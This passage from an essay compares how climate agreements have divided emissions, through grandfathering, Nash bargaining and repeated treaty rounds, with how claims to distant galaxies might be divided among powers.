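Seemingly technical choices can have the same effect. In 2025 Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues pointed out that many calculations of countries' fair shares start from present emissions and move gradually towards a fairer level. Each update starts from the latest emissions, which rewards countries that delayed cutting theirs. Their alternative applies the fair shares immediately, and countries that can't cut that fast would have to pay for reductions elsewhere. Anyone who calculates shares of space from present holdings, even as a temporary starting point, would be making a similar choice.

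### How far the comparison applies to space

Grandfathering differs from dividing by power, though the two are easy to confuse because high emitters are often powerful. A low-lying island has a very weak disagreement point even if its past emissions are large. Suppose two countries have equal emissions, and without a deal, warming would cost one of them 60 units and the other 20. They could prevent it by making cuts that cost 40 in total. Grandfathering gives them equal allowances, so each makes half of the cuts and pays 20. Under the Nash solution, both must gain equally from the deal, so the vulnerable country pays the full 40 and each ends up 20 units better off than with no deal.

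The climate record is therefore only indirect evidence about division according to power. The United States' refusal to join Kyoto is better evidence than the treaty's percentage targets, because it shows what a strong party did when it disliked the terms.

The arguments that past use justifies a larger share are also much weaker for distant galaxies. Knight's reason doesn't apply because nobody depends on these galaxies yet, and neither does Bovens's, because nobody has invested in them in good faith. Caney quotes the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, who thinks equal shares are a plausible reading of equality for a common resource "to which no one can claim a natural or preexisting individual entitlement". That description fits unclaimed galaxies better than an atmosphere that industry has used for two centuries.

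It might not describe them for long. The first settlers to reach other galaxies would leave billions for everyone else, just as the first boats left plenty of room on the lake. If Bovens is right, the settlers could gain a claim to whatever they put to use before galaxies became scarce. People who want equal shares therefore have a reason to agree on them before anyone sends ships.

Delay uses up a much larger share of the carbon budget than of the reachable galaxies. While governments argued about how to divide the budget, high emitters kept using it, so the lack of an agreement has in practice favoured them. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that by the end of 2025 only 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide could still be emitted for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, about four years of emissions. Arguing for thirty years about how to divide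 the galaxies would put only about 90 of them out of reach, although one party might become strong enough in that time to ignore the others.

Climate talks also repeat. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the other members can adjust their targets each time. Weak countries that accepted poor terms in one round can ask for better ones in the next. If a division of space were permanent, a country couldn't make up for a bad deal in a later round, so it would have more reason to hold out for a good one.

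Nearly every country joined a climate agreement under a compromise that let each choose its own share, but this approach would work badly for dividing space. When countries' emission targets add up to too much, the planet warms and everyone bears some of the harm. If one power claims 60% of the galaxies and another claims 70%, both claim at least 30% of them, and the powers would have to negotiate or fight over those galaxies.
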